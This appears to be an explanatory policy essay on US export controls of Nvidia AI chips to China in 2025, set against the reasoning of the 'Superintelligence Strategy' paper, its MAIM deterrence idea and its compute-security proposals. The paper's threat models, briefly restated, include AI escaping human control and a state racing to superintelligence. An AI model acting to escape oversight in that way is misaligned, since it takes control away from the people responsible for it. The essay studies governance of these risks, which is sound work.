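# US AI chip sales to China in 2025, judged by the logic of superintelligence nonproliferation

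## AI chips and US export controls before April 2025

US export controls require companies to get a government license before shipping the most powerful AI chips to China and some other countries. The government introduced these rules in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned the H20, a chip that Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, had weakened for the Chinese market. That summer it let sales resume in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December it approved the H200, a much stronger chip. Weeks before the April ban, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had published "Superintelligence Strategy", a plan for handling AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Whether the sales departed from that plan's reasoning depends partly on what these chips can do and on what the rules had allowed before.

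### What an AI chip does

Current AI models are very large collections of numbers, called weights. Running a model means multiplying its weights by other numbers and adding up the results. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *A Guide to AI TOPS and NPU Performance Metrics*, an industry explainer, puts this multiply-accumulate operation at the core of AI workloads. An AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that do these operations in parallel, next to fast memory that holds the weights. Its speed depends on how many operations the units can do per second and on its memory bandwidth, which is how many bytes per second the memory can deliver to them. The computing power that such chips supply is known as "compute".

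Training builds a model, and it depends mostly on the first speed. The chip works through many examples at once, so it fetches a weight from memory and then uses it in a great many multiplications before it needs the next one. The memory mostly keeps up and the arithmetic sets the pace. (Large models also need thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the links between chips matter too.)

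Inference is running the finished model to produce answers or actions. A language model writes its answer one fragment of a word at a time, and the chip has to read all the weights again for each fragment. If a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, the H20, which reads 4 trillion bytes per second, needs 17.5 milliseconds to read them. The arithmetic for each fragment takes only about half a millisecond, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. The H200 does arithmetic almost seven times as fast, but it still needs 14.6 milliseconds to read the weights, so it is only a fifth faster on this task.

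That example favors the H20 about as much as possible. A company with many users processes their requests in batches, so each reading of the weights serves a whole batch. Around 40 simultaneous users are enough to keep the H20's arithmetic units fully busy, and beyond that the H200's advantage grows. Processing a long prompt is also mostly arithmetic. Training now includes a good deal of inference, because in reinforcement learning a model makes many attempts and the developers' software adjusts the weights according to how good they were. The distinction between "training chips" and "inference chips" is therefore one of degree.

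### How an export license works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls. The exporter applies for the license, so Nvidia or a firm that builds servers with its chips would normally apply for a sale of Nvidia chips to a Chinese internet company. According to the National Law Review, a legal news site, a typical application lists the goods' technical specifications, quantities and values, names the buyers and their owners, and explains how the buyers will use the goods.

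*Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes the procedure. Officials consider the item, its intended use, the reliability of every party and any intelligence they have. Within nine days, BIS either decides the case or refers it to other departments. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application. They have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that makes no recommendation is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case moves up through a series of committees, and the head of a dissenting department can ultimately appeal to the president. The whole process should take at most 90 days, not counting time BIS spends checking on a buyer or negotiating conditions with the applicant. Before refusing an application, BIS sends a notice of intent to deny, and the applicant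 has 20 days to respond.

A license covers only the goods, uses and parties in the application, and BIS can revoke it without notice. Because a license only permits exports, an exporter can hold one without selling anything.

Each kind of item and destination has a review policy that guides officials' decisions on license applications. Under a presumption of denial, the answer is no unless the applicant can show why its case should be an exception. Under case-by-case review, there is no default, and officials weigh each application on its facts. Some destinations have a presumption of approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the same formal power under every policy, so it can approve a sale despite a presumption of denial or refuse one under case-by-case review. The policies differ in practice largely because a presumption of denial discourages companies from applying. When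 BIS moved chips of the H200's class from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it expected 100 more applications a year for that reason.

### The performance lines of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its reasons for the first controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and planning, to design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones, and to track its own citizens. BIS also cited China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and defense industry and so makes it hard to tell which goods will end up in a weapons program. The stated worry was about military and police uses, but the license requirement applied to advanced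 chips for any buyer in China, with a presumption of denial for most applications. The policy amounted to compute denial, the withholding of advanced chips from a rival state to slow its AI development, well over two years before the Strategy appeared.

BIS classed a chip as advanced, and required a license to export it, if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also reached 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic speed. Nvidia's A100, its main AI chip of 2020, narrowly met both thresholds.

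The controls covered only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could comply by lowering one. It slowed the links between its next chip, the H100, and other chips, left the speed of its AI arithmetic unchanged, and sold the result in China as the H800. The later H200, which Washington approved for sale to China in December 2025, has the same arithmetic speed as the H100. So until the autumn of 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy a chip that did AI arithmetic as fast as the H200, though with less memory and slower links.

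BIS closed that route in October 2023. It had learned, as it explained in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), that chips outside the first rule could offer nearly the same capability for training AI models. It dropped the test of link speed and gave the arithmetic measure a new name and a cleaner definition, total processing performance (TPP):

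TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

TPP is summed over all processing units on the chip. The formula multiplies by 2 because a multiply-accumulate consists of a multiplication and an addition. Data sheets already count these as two operations, so in practice TPP is the data-sheet speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits. Multiplying by the bit length makes different number formats comparable, so a chip that does twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers gets the same TPP either way. If the formats give different results, the highest one counts.

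BIS also added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimeters. Without it a buyer could have ordered a larger number of small chips, each under the TPP line, and combined them. For chips meant for data centers, the new lines were as follows:

- A chip needed a license if its TPP was 4,800 or more, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. For China the presumption of denial applied.
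- A weaker chip could go to China after the exporter notified BIS, which had 25 days to object. This tier took in chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2 (in both cases below 5.92).
- Chips below all of these lines needed neither step under this part of the rules.

In the same rule, BIS extended the license requirement to more countries because it was concerned about diversion, in which a legally sold chip is moved to a buyer or country not allowed to have it. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China.

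### How Nvidia built the H20

Nvidia had new chips for China ready within weeks. The research firm SemiAnalysis published their specifications in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* and described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on both performance and density. The H20 fits that description. Its TPP is 2,368, 32 points below the 2,400 line, and Nvidia would have had to notify BIS of its sales if the chip had been two percent faster. The H20 uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, 814 square millimeters, with most of the arithmetic capability disabled. This gives it a density of about 2.9, below the line of 3.2.

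BIS had designed the rule's limits around training. The rule did not limit memory bandwidth, and after the 2023 change it did not limit links between chips either. Nvidia took advantage of both gaps with the H20, which has full-speed links and more memory bandwidth than the H100, and is good at inference but poor at training. SemiAnalysis reported that one of the new China chips, evidently the H20, was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at language-model inference. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, calls the H20 "arguably more powerful than the H100 for serving inference."

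*Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*, by the research group Epoch AI, cites estimates that roughly one million Nvidia chips were legally delivered to China in 2024, most of them H20s and H800s. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s up to April 2025, equivalent to about 224,000 H100s in operations per second. Another ChinaTalk article, *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, argues that operations per second are a more accurate measure than the number of chips. That seems right for training, but for inference the conversion understates what China bought, as ChinaTalk acknowledges for the H20.

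### Comparing the H20, the H200 and Blackwell

Nvidia lists the H20 at 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the H200 at 989 trillion. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of 2,368 for the H20 and 15,824 for the H200. Other published figures agree. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* puts one Blackwell product at 2,500 trillion operations per second, 153 percent above the H200, which implies 988 trillion for the H200. ChinaTalk's conversion of H20s into H100s implies 148 trillion for the H20. Nvidia often advertises speeds twice as high, but BIS does not count these higher speeds, which hold only for "sparse" calculations that skip half of the numbers as zeros.

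The table adds the B200, a chip of Blackwell, the generation that followed the H200's Hopper generation.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | up to 192 GB | 8.0 TB/s |

Published multiples for the H200 differ a lot, mostly because they compare it with different things. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compared it with another chip in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, writing that the H200 would be "almost 6x as powerful as the H20". The ratio of the two chips' TPPs is actually 6.7, and the lower number probably comes from confusing "5.7 times more" with "6.7 times as much".

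The Institute for Progress also says the H200 exceeds the export control thresholds by "almost 10x". That figure fits only the lowest threshold, 1,600, since the H200's performance score of 15,824 is 9.9 times as high. But that threshold applies only in combination with a density test, and Nvidia legally sold the H20 even though it was above 1,600. A data-center chip needs a license at 4,800 whatever its density, and the H200's score is 3.3 times that. These multiples don't account for memory bandwidth, on which the H200 beats the H20 by 20 percent.

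### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration introduced a much broader measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It would have created a worldwide tiered licensing system for advanced chips and new controls on the weights of certain AI models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule would mainly have affected third countries. It would have changed little for direct sales to China, since the presumption of denial already covered the strongest chips.

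Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. It formally took effect on January 13, 2025, but its main compliance date was May 15, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), the Commerce Department announced on May 13 that it would rescind the rule, and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told BIS enforcement officials to ignore it. The department promised a replacement, but BIS did not formally remove most of the old text until November 19, 2026. For the year and a half in between, the rule remained in the regulations but was not enforced. Parts of it had restated older BIS guidance, and exporters could not be sure which of those parts still applied.

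## What the Superintelligence Strategy said about chips in March 2025

In March 2025, two months before companies would have had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) set out a plan for the arrival of superintelligence in which chips were one item among many. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. The paper, the Strategy for short, has two versions, and the details on chips are in the longer "expert version". Most of the Strategy's material on controlling chips concerns terrorists, though some passages support the view that the United States should keep chips from China.

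### Three lines of effort

"Superintelligence Strategy" starts from three dangers: a rival state that uses AI to dominate all others, terrorists who use it to make bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure, and AI that escapes human control. It then rejects three existing plans. The first, a "hands-off" policy, would put no limits on AI developers or chip sales. The second, a voluntary moratorium, would fail because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it and neither side could verify that the other had stopped. The third, which an advisory commission to Congress had suggested, was a US "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence first. The paper argues that satellites would easily spot the project's facility and that China would sabotage or attack it before it could succeed.

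Superintelligence Strategy proposes a plan of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. According to its appendix on metrics, deterrence is meant to constrain the intent of superpowers, nonproliferation to constrain the capabilities of rogue actors, and competitiveness to improve a country's power relative to other states. The paper treats superpowers and rogue actors differently because a government has a lot to lose, so threats can restrain it. A terrorist group may not care about threats, so the remaining option is to keep it from getting the means to do harm.

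In a podcast interview the same month, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said that by "rogue actors" he meant terrorists and others who are imprudent or have no instinct for self-preservation. He did not count China among them. He expected China and the United States to cooperate in keeping chips from rogue actors, since neither country would gain from those actors having dangerous AI.

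Compute denial, which the United States had practiced since 2022, fits awkwardly into this scheme. It limits a superpower's capabilities, whereas deterrence works on a superpower's intent and nonproliferation limits the capabilities of terrorists and rogue states. When Hendrycks presented the paper to other AI safety researchers, he acknowledged that it focused on terrorists and rogue states, though he thought that preventing powerful states from acquiring compute was worth considering. Compute denial belongs under competitiveness, if it fits anywhere in the Strategy, because a country can gain relative power by holding another one back. However, the summary in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* mentions only domestic chip production under that heading. It puts its advice on tracking chips and preventing smuggling under nonproliferation, and it doesn't address whether to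 sell chips to China.

### How MAIM works

Superintelligence Strategy calls its form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The argument starts from an AI that is good at AI research. Hendrycks asked Frazier and colleagues to imagine a company with about 200 researchers that gains 100,000 excellent artificial ones, each working at 100 times human speed. A state that started such a process might have superintelligence a year later. If it kept control, it might find a way to neutralize its rivals' nuclear weapons, and if it lost control, every country would be in danger. Its rivals lose either way, so they have good reason to stop the project before it finishes.

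Superintelligence Strategy argues that rival states also have the means to stop a bid for an AI monopoly. Spies can read an AI company's internal messages. Hackers or insiders can sabotage a training run so that the model comes out worse, and the victim may not notice because training runs are unpredictable anyway. If that fails, a state can openly attack the data center's cooling systems or a nearby power plant, then use missiles, and finally threaten assets unrelated to AI. Burying the data center would not help much, because insiders and hackers could still get in. It would also make construction take three to five times as long, and total costs could reach several hundred billion dollars. According to the paper, a government that understands this would expect to lose its project and so would not start it. Both superpowers would have strong AI, and neither would try for a monopoly.

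The deterrence chapter does not include withholding chips among these escalating threats. Its one recommendation about who should have chips again concerns "rogue regimes or extremist factions". Threats only work on actors who weigh the consequences, so Superintelligence Strategy recommends preventing smuggling to keep large numbers of chips with states that do.

Whether this is a safe way to treat China depends largely on whether MAIM would work, and there are reasons to doubt it. Governments have only occasionally attacked each other's weapons programs, and North Korea built nuclear weapons although much stronger countries wanted to prevent it. The training run that will lead to superintelligence is also harder to recognize than a uranium plant. Cyberattacks might delay a project by only weeks when the attacker needs a delay of years. If threats of sabotage can't stop a Chinese project,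 a shortage of chips may be the main thing that slows it, and selling chips becomes much riskier. Superintelligence Strategy assumes that sabotage is available and effective, which probably explains why it could leave China's chip supply mostly alone.

### Compute security

The nonproliferation chapter covers chips, AI model weights, and safeguards against misuse of the models. The part on chips is called compute security. Its main goal is to treat advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium", which means knowing where they are and keeping them from rogue actors.

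Chips are attractive to regulators because they are physical objects that have to be shipped, while data and algorithms can be copied. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that compute largely determines what an AI can do, and they cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute that went into models and the models' scores on standard tests. Newer models tend to have better algorithms as well as more compute, so compute can't account for all of the improvement. They conclude that export controls substantially limit what rogue actors can do. The same evidence suggests that export controls would limit what China can do, but this chapter of *Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't draw that conclusion.

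Superintelligence Strategy proposes a system that is largely record-keeping. A seller would apply for a license that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. BIS licenses already covered goods and parties in much this way, but the proposal would add a record that tracks each chip after delivery. Companies with a good compliance history might earn an exemption, but only if they reported every resale and relocation. Officials would also verify that broken and obsolete chips had been decommissioned, to prevent anyone from writing off a chip and then secretly selling it.

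Because owners can falsify records, the Superintelligence Strategy calls for more enforcement officers to visit data centers and compare the chips there with the declared inventory. Tamper-evident cameras would monitor the sites between visits, and satellite images would help find undeclared data centers. Offenders could face fines, criminal charges or a ban on future shipments.

Superintelligence Strategy suggests checking chips' locations through their firmware, the software closest to the hardware, which manufacturers can update without redesigning the chip. The chip would exchange signals with several servers in known places, and the delays would show the maximum distance it could be from each. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometers away. A smuggler could delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but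 couldn't make it seem closer as long as the chip signed its answers cryptographically. Without the signature, another computer near the server could reply in its place. The paper estimates that this method would locate chips within tens to hundreds of kilometers, which it considers enough to identify the country. That would distinguish Singapore from China, but not from the Malaysian city just across the strait.

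A chip could then shut down if it detected that it was in the wrong place. *Superintelligence Strategy* also describes chips that need regular cryptographic permission to keep running, chips that connect only to others on an approved list, and chips that do only inference until someone authorizes training. Limits on connections and training could matter in a sale to a rival state, since they restrict what the buyer can do with chips it legally owns. However, a lock on training would not block all of it, because reinforcement learning includes so much inference. The paper does not claim that firmware would provide perfect security. It presents firmware as a supplement to export controls that would reduce the number of working chips smugglers have.

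Superintelligence Strategy also discusses China's own chips. It argues that if the United States begins to treat advanced chips like fissile material, this may encourage China to do the same, which would benefit both countries. It cites as precedent the Nunn–Lugar program, through which the United States helped secure enriched uranium and chemical weapons in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. The proposal assumes that China has chips worth safeguarding. It doesn't follow that Americans should supply them, since the uranium was already in Russia. Still, if the paper's main aim had been for China to go without chips, there would have been little reason to discuss how China should safeguard them.

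### The passages about China

Superintelligence Strategy contains some support for restricting China's access to chips. In one example, a facility in Singapore obtains chips under a valid license and then illegally sends them to China, which suggests that the paper is not concerned only with terrorists. But in that example, officials would catch the facility because the chips were no longer where the inventory placed them. A licensed sale to a known data center in China would create no such mismatch. The example is therefore stronger evidence for strictly enforcing export rules than for what those rules should be.

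Superintelligence Strategy is more direct in rejecting the hands-off strategy, which it describes as neither credible nor coherent from a national security perspective. According to the paper, supporters of that strategy oppose export controls and would sell chips "to whoever can pay, including adversaries". The paper therefore clearly opposes unrestricted sales to adversaries, a term that almost certainly includes China in an American paper of 2025. But the hands-off strategy also included no mandatory testing and the open release of all advanced US models, so one could reject it as a whole and still license the sale of a particular chip.

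The competitiveness chapter has a third passage of this kind, on Taiwan, where nearly all high-end AI chips are made. Superintelligence Strategy says the West has a "decisive AI chip advantage" that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could reverse. It recommends building chip factories at home, which would protect the Western supply without reducing China's. But Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the US and China were roughly tied in models and data, that China had somewhat of an edge in energy, and that chips were the main US advantage. If he is right, the US has a strong reason not to sell China chips, whatever happens to Taiwan.

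The clearest hint is a diagram at the start of the same chapter, which lists the economic goal as guaranteed access to AI chips "through domestic manufacturing and export controls". Since the chapter is about relative power between states, these controls are presumably aimed at states rather than terrorists, but the chapter never explains them. Section 6.2.1, on manufacturing, ends with the sentence "We now turn to a restrictive rather than constructive AI chip strategy", but the next section is about making it easier for foreign AI scientists to immigrate.

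The sentence is in both versions of the paper, which Hendrycks and colleagues posted on March 7 and April 14, 2025. A section is probably missing, because the table of contents in an online edition skips from 6.2.1, on manufacturing, to 6.2.3, on immigration. A lost section on export controls would also explain the diagram. It might have recommended anything from better licensing to a complete ban on sales to China, or Hendrycks and colleagues might have moved its content to the compute security part, which has its own pages on export controls. The promise therefore shows that they had some restriction in mind as a way to compete, but not which one.

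However, in introducing MAIM, Superintelligence Strategy says that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". If so, compute denial becomes dangerous when it works too well. The further China fell behind, the more reason it would have to sabotage American data centers, or perhaps to move against Taiwan. Because the sentence refers only to a "large" disadvantage, it is compatible with a moderate American lead and with the export controls needed to keep it. It also applies to the United States, which would not accept being far behind China.

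Other passages support the same reading. Superintelligence Strategy advises superpowers to compete in chip production and drones rather than try to be the only state with capable AI. It proposes securing American model weights only against well-funded terrorists and disloyal insiders, not against China. It argues that security against China would take years and would drive out the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies.

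The Strategy doesn't discuss what that concession implies for chips. A stolen model still needs chips to run. If the United States can't keep its model weights from China, then China's supply of compute is one of the few remaining limits on how much it could use them. This is probably the best argument for compute denial that one can build from the Strategy's premises.

Taken together, the passages rule out selling chips to China without restrictions, and they also rule out using chips to seek an American monopoly on advanced AI. That leaves a wide range in between, and the paper has no figure for how much compute China should have. (The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center's advocacy arm, later argued outright against selling chips to adversaries.)

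### Are chips like enriched uranium?

The comparison is older than the Strategy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likens training an AI model to enriching uranium and calls the analogy imperfect but encouraging. Both require an important input that is hard to produce and that governments could regulate. In this analogy, chips look more like centrifuges than uranium, since they do the processing and can be reused.

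Nuclear inspectors care about enrichment capacity because it determines the "breakout time", the minimum time a state needs to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The number and speed of a country's chips similarly determine how quickly it can train an AI model. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train and the chips average 40 percent of their listed 16-bit speed, a data center with 100,000 H200s would finish in about 29 days, while one with 100,000 H20s would need about 196 days. Under these assumptions, selling H200s instead of H20s would shorten training by more than five months.

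Chips can be treated like uranium and still be sold. Countries trade low-enriched uranium for power plants, and the buyers accept inspections. Governments try hardest to prevent trade in weapons-grade material. Like enrichment levels, the performance thresholds in US chip rules separate what a buyer can get easily from what needs special permission. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) extends the parallel to institutions by proposing a "Secure Chips Agreement" and an international AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Stronger export controls would preserve the option of using the American and allied hold on compute to support the agency.

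Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, rejects the comparison between AI chips and nuclear weapons, judging by the Tom's Hardware article *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid*. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI.) He has a commercial interest in rejecting it, but there is a serious objection to the comparison, because AI chips are mass-market goods that companies buy by the million, mostly for ordinary commercial work.

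AI chips also become obsolete quickly. Nvidia's B200 does roughly seven times as much arithmetic per second as the A100 of 2020. Enriched uranium from 1960 is about as useful now as it was then, so a government that tracks it deals with a fairly stable stock. A government that tracks chips faces a new generation every couple of years and has to keep raising its performance threshold, or ordinary products will eventually cross it.

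AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that governments can't restrict access to any AI input as effectively as they can to plutonium and enriched uranium. Compute comes closest. A bomb can't work without the right material, but an AI developer can often make do with more chips of a weaker kind. Seven H20s do slightly more arithmetic than one H200, although connecting them loses some efficiency.

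Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that events have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint. It cites algorithmic adaptation, gaps in enforcement and a grey market that is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it. Better algorithms are a particular problem for the Strategy's main purpose because they reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability, so over time officials would have to worry about smaller and smaller groups of missing chips. A terrorist who downloads a finished model can skip training and needs only enough hardware to run it. Tracking chips does little to prevent that, which is why the Strategy also covers securing model weights.

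The best reply is that few companies can make these chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that the supply chain for high-end chips is highly concentrated, while uranium sources, processing equipment and nuclear facilities are relatively spread out. In this respect chips are easier to control than uranium. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. TSMC of Taiwan dominates production of the most advanced chips, as AI Frontiers acknowledges.

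The high price of AI chips also makes them easier to control. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that they cost $30,000 or more each, so 100,000 of them cost at least $3 billion, and they need a large building with a great deal of electricity. Obsolescence also helps regulators, because a smuggled chip loses much of its value within a few years and, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, each new generation can come with better security features. Unlike uranium, chips can be built to report their location.

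This reply seems convincing for large clusters in the hands of terrorists, but less so for small ones. If officials lose track of one percent of a million chips, 10,000 are missing. The 2023 paper also lists some disadvantages of chips. Centrifuges scatter particles that inspectors can detect from a distance, and AI has no obvious equivalent. Governments negotiated nuclear inspections after everyone had seen what the weapons could do, while some of the risks from AI are still more speculative.

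The reply supports compute denial only for a limited time, because the concentration that makes control possible lasts only until China builds its own chip industry. Hendrycks and colleagues note that China was already investing the equivalent of a US CHIPS Act in chip manufacturing every year, which Hendrycks put at roughly $50 billion. The uranium analogy is therefore a better argument for knowing where chips are than for expecting to keep them from China indefinitely.

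### Three tests for a chip sale

Two metrics in the appendix directly concern chips: the number of high-end AI chips whose location is unknown, for compute security, and the percentage of high-end AI chips made domestically, for economic strength. None of the metrics counts the chips that a rival state owns.

The three tests in the table are derived from the metrics in *Superintelligence Strategy* and the arguments behind them. Hendrycks and colleagues did not propose tests for chip sales themselves.

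| Test | Line of effort | Metrics in the Strategy | Question to ask about a sale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Custody | Nonproliferation | High-end chips with location unknown | Is each chip's location known, and is the chip out of reach of rogue actors? |
| Relative power | Competitiveness | Share of high-end chips made domestically; share of GDP from AI | Does the sale strengthen or weaken the United States relative to China? |
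| Stability of deterrence | Deterrence | Critical software flaws that could disable a major AI project | Does the sale make a bid for AI dominance, or an attack to prevent one, more likely? |

The custody test is closest to the text of Superintelligence Strategy. A sale to a Chinese company can pass if the chips go to a known data center and stay there, and a sale to a friendly country can fail if they don't. A ban can also do badly if it drives buyers to smugglers, because officials can't locate smuggled chips. Custody is hard to verify in China because American inspectors need the Chinese government's permission to enter a data center, so location checks in the chips would matter more there than in most places.

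The Strategy's metrics are poor guides to how chip sales affect relative power. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips mostly in Taiwan, so selling some of them to China barely changes the share that the United States makes at home. The appendix's stated purpose for this line of effort, improving relative power over other states, is a more useful guide. A sale adds to China's compute and, if chips are scarce, leaves less for American buyers. It also brings in revenue for Nvidia and may take customers from Chinese chipmakers. Which effects are larger depends on how many chips China buys, how good they are, and what it could have made or bought instead.

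The stability test is the most speculative, and it matters only if MAIM works at least to some degree. Chip sales have little effect on how many software flaws an attacker can use, so the test rests on the argument about large disadvantages. A sale could increase stability by narrowing a gap that China would otherwise find intolerable. It could also give China enough compute to try for superintelligence, or make both sides think the race is close enough to be worth the risk. How the chips are distributed also matters, because a few large data centers are easier to watch and disable than hundreds of small ones with the same total number of chips.

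The Strategy has no rule for weighing custody against relative power, though a sale can pass one test and fail the other. If the United States sold China a million of its best chips, with a perfect record of where each one was, the sale would do well on custody and probably very badly on relative power.

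## The H20 ban of April 2025 and its reversal

A month after the Strategy appeared, the US government stopped Nvidia's H20 sales to China, then allowed them again that summer. Nvidia still sold hardly any H20s there, mostly because the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying them. The April decision was clearly compute denial. The reversal is harder to classify because the officials behind it gave several reasons that are hard to reconcile.

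### The license requirement of April 9

Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated April 15, is the main public account of the ban. According to the notice, the US government told the company on April 9 that it needed a license to export the H20 to China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The requirement also covered other countries under a US arms embargo, and any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in any of these countries. A Chinese internet company therefore couldn't avoid the requirement by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore. On April 14 officials added that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future".

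Nvidia could still apply for licenses, so this was not strictly a ban, but sales to China stopped at once. The distinction became important in the summer, because officials could restart the trade by approving applications, without changing any rule. The government had notified Nvidia directly instead of publishing a regulation, so no official text explained the decision and there was no period for public comment. Fortune (2025) reported that Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Nvidia's main American rival, faced the same requirement for its China chip, the MI308.

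The license requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, the bandwidth of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. Nvidia had built the H20 by using a gap in the 2023 rule, which this requirement closed. A chip that computed even more slowly would still have needed a license if it matched the H20's memory bandwidth.

Memory bandwidth had also become more important since 2023. The newest models generated long chains of reasoning before answering, which required much more inference, a task the H20 does well. David Feith, a former White House official for technology and national security, told a Senate committee that the H20's memory bandwidth makes it useful for large-scale AI deployment (Feith 2026, *AI and the American Dream*).

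The government gave Nvidia a different reason, the risk that the chips would be used in a Chinese supercomputer or diverted to one. Exporters already needed a license for chips they knew were going into such a machine. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that performs at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within about 1,200 cubic meters. An H20 performs roughly 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so around 4,500 of them in one hall are enough, which is a small cluster by the standards of large AI companies.

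Some people thought Chinese companies had already crossed this line. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters story, quotes a group that accused the internet company Tencent of installing H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely in breach of existing controls". The group made a similar accusation about the machine the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The government did not confirm these accusations, but they show why the older rule was hard to enforce. It depended on what the exporter knew about the buyer's plans, and buyers don't have to disclose how many chips they will put in one building. Requiring a license for every H20 avoided this problem but also stopped sales for ordinary inference, a use the official reason did not mention.

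### The reported reprieve

Feng and Allyn (2025), in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, reported for NPR on April 9 that the White House had put planned restrictions on the H20 on hold. The government notified Nvidia of the restrictions that same day. The week before, Nvidia's Jensen Huang had attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at President Trump's Florida club. Officials had been preparing the controls for months, and people in the industry widely expected them.

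NPR linked the change of mind to Nvidia's promise to invest in American AI data centers, according to DatacenterDynamics' *US govt decides not to further restrict Nvidia H20 exports to China*, though it was unclear whether Huang had spoken to Trump himself. The story relied on two unnamed sources. If they were right, the reprieve lasted a few days at most and was probably over before the public heard of it. The story is weak evidence of how the administration decided, but the August deal makes it more plausible that officials were already weighing a security control against a company's promises.

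### What the ban cost

Nvidia's shares fell almost 7 percent in after-hours trading when it disclosed the requirement, and AMD's fell 7.6 percent. Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for chips it could no longer sell and components it had agreed to buy. Nvidia (2025) reported an actual charge of $4.5 billion for the quarter that ended on April 27. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in that quarter before the ban, about a tenth of its revenue, and missed another $2.5 billion in sales because it could not ship the chips. It expected to miss about $8 billion more in sales the following quarter.

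Nvidia complained in its *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (its fiscal year 2026 began in January 2025) that the government allowed no grace period for selling existing stock. It also told investors that the H20 had no market outside China, which proved slightly too pessimistic. In the next quarter, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer elsewhere that needed no license, and it reversed $180 million of the earlier charge, according to its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). AMD took a charge of about $800 million for the MI308.

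The missed sales also give a rough idea of how much compute the ban withheld. Nvidia's figures add up to $10.5 billion between April 9 and late July, or 875,000 chips if an H20 cost about $12,000. Those chips would have supplied as much arithmetic as about 130,000 H200s, but as much memory bandwidth as about 730,000. So the ban withheld a moderate amount of training capacity and a great deal of inference capacity. The real loss to China was probably smaller, because some of the orders must have been stockpiling by companies that saw the ban coming.

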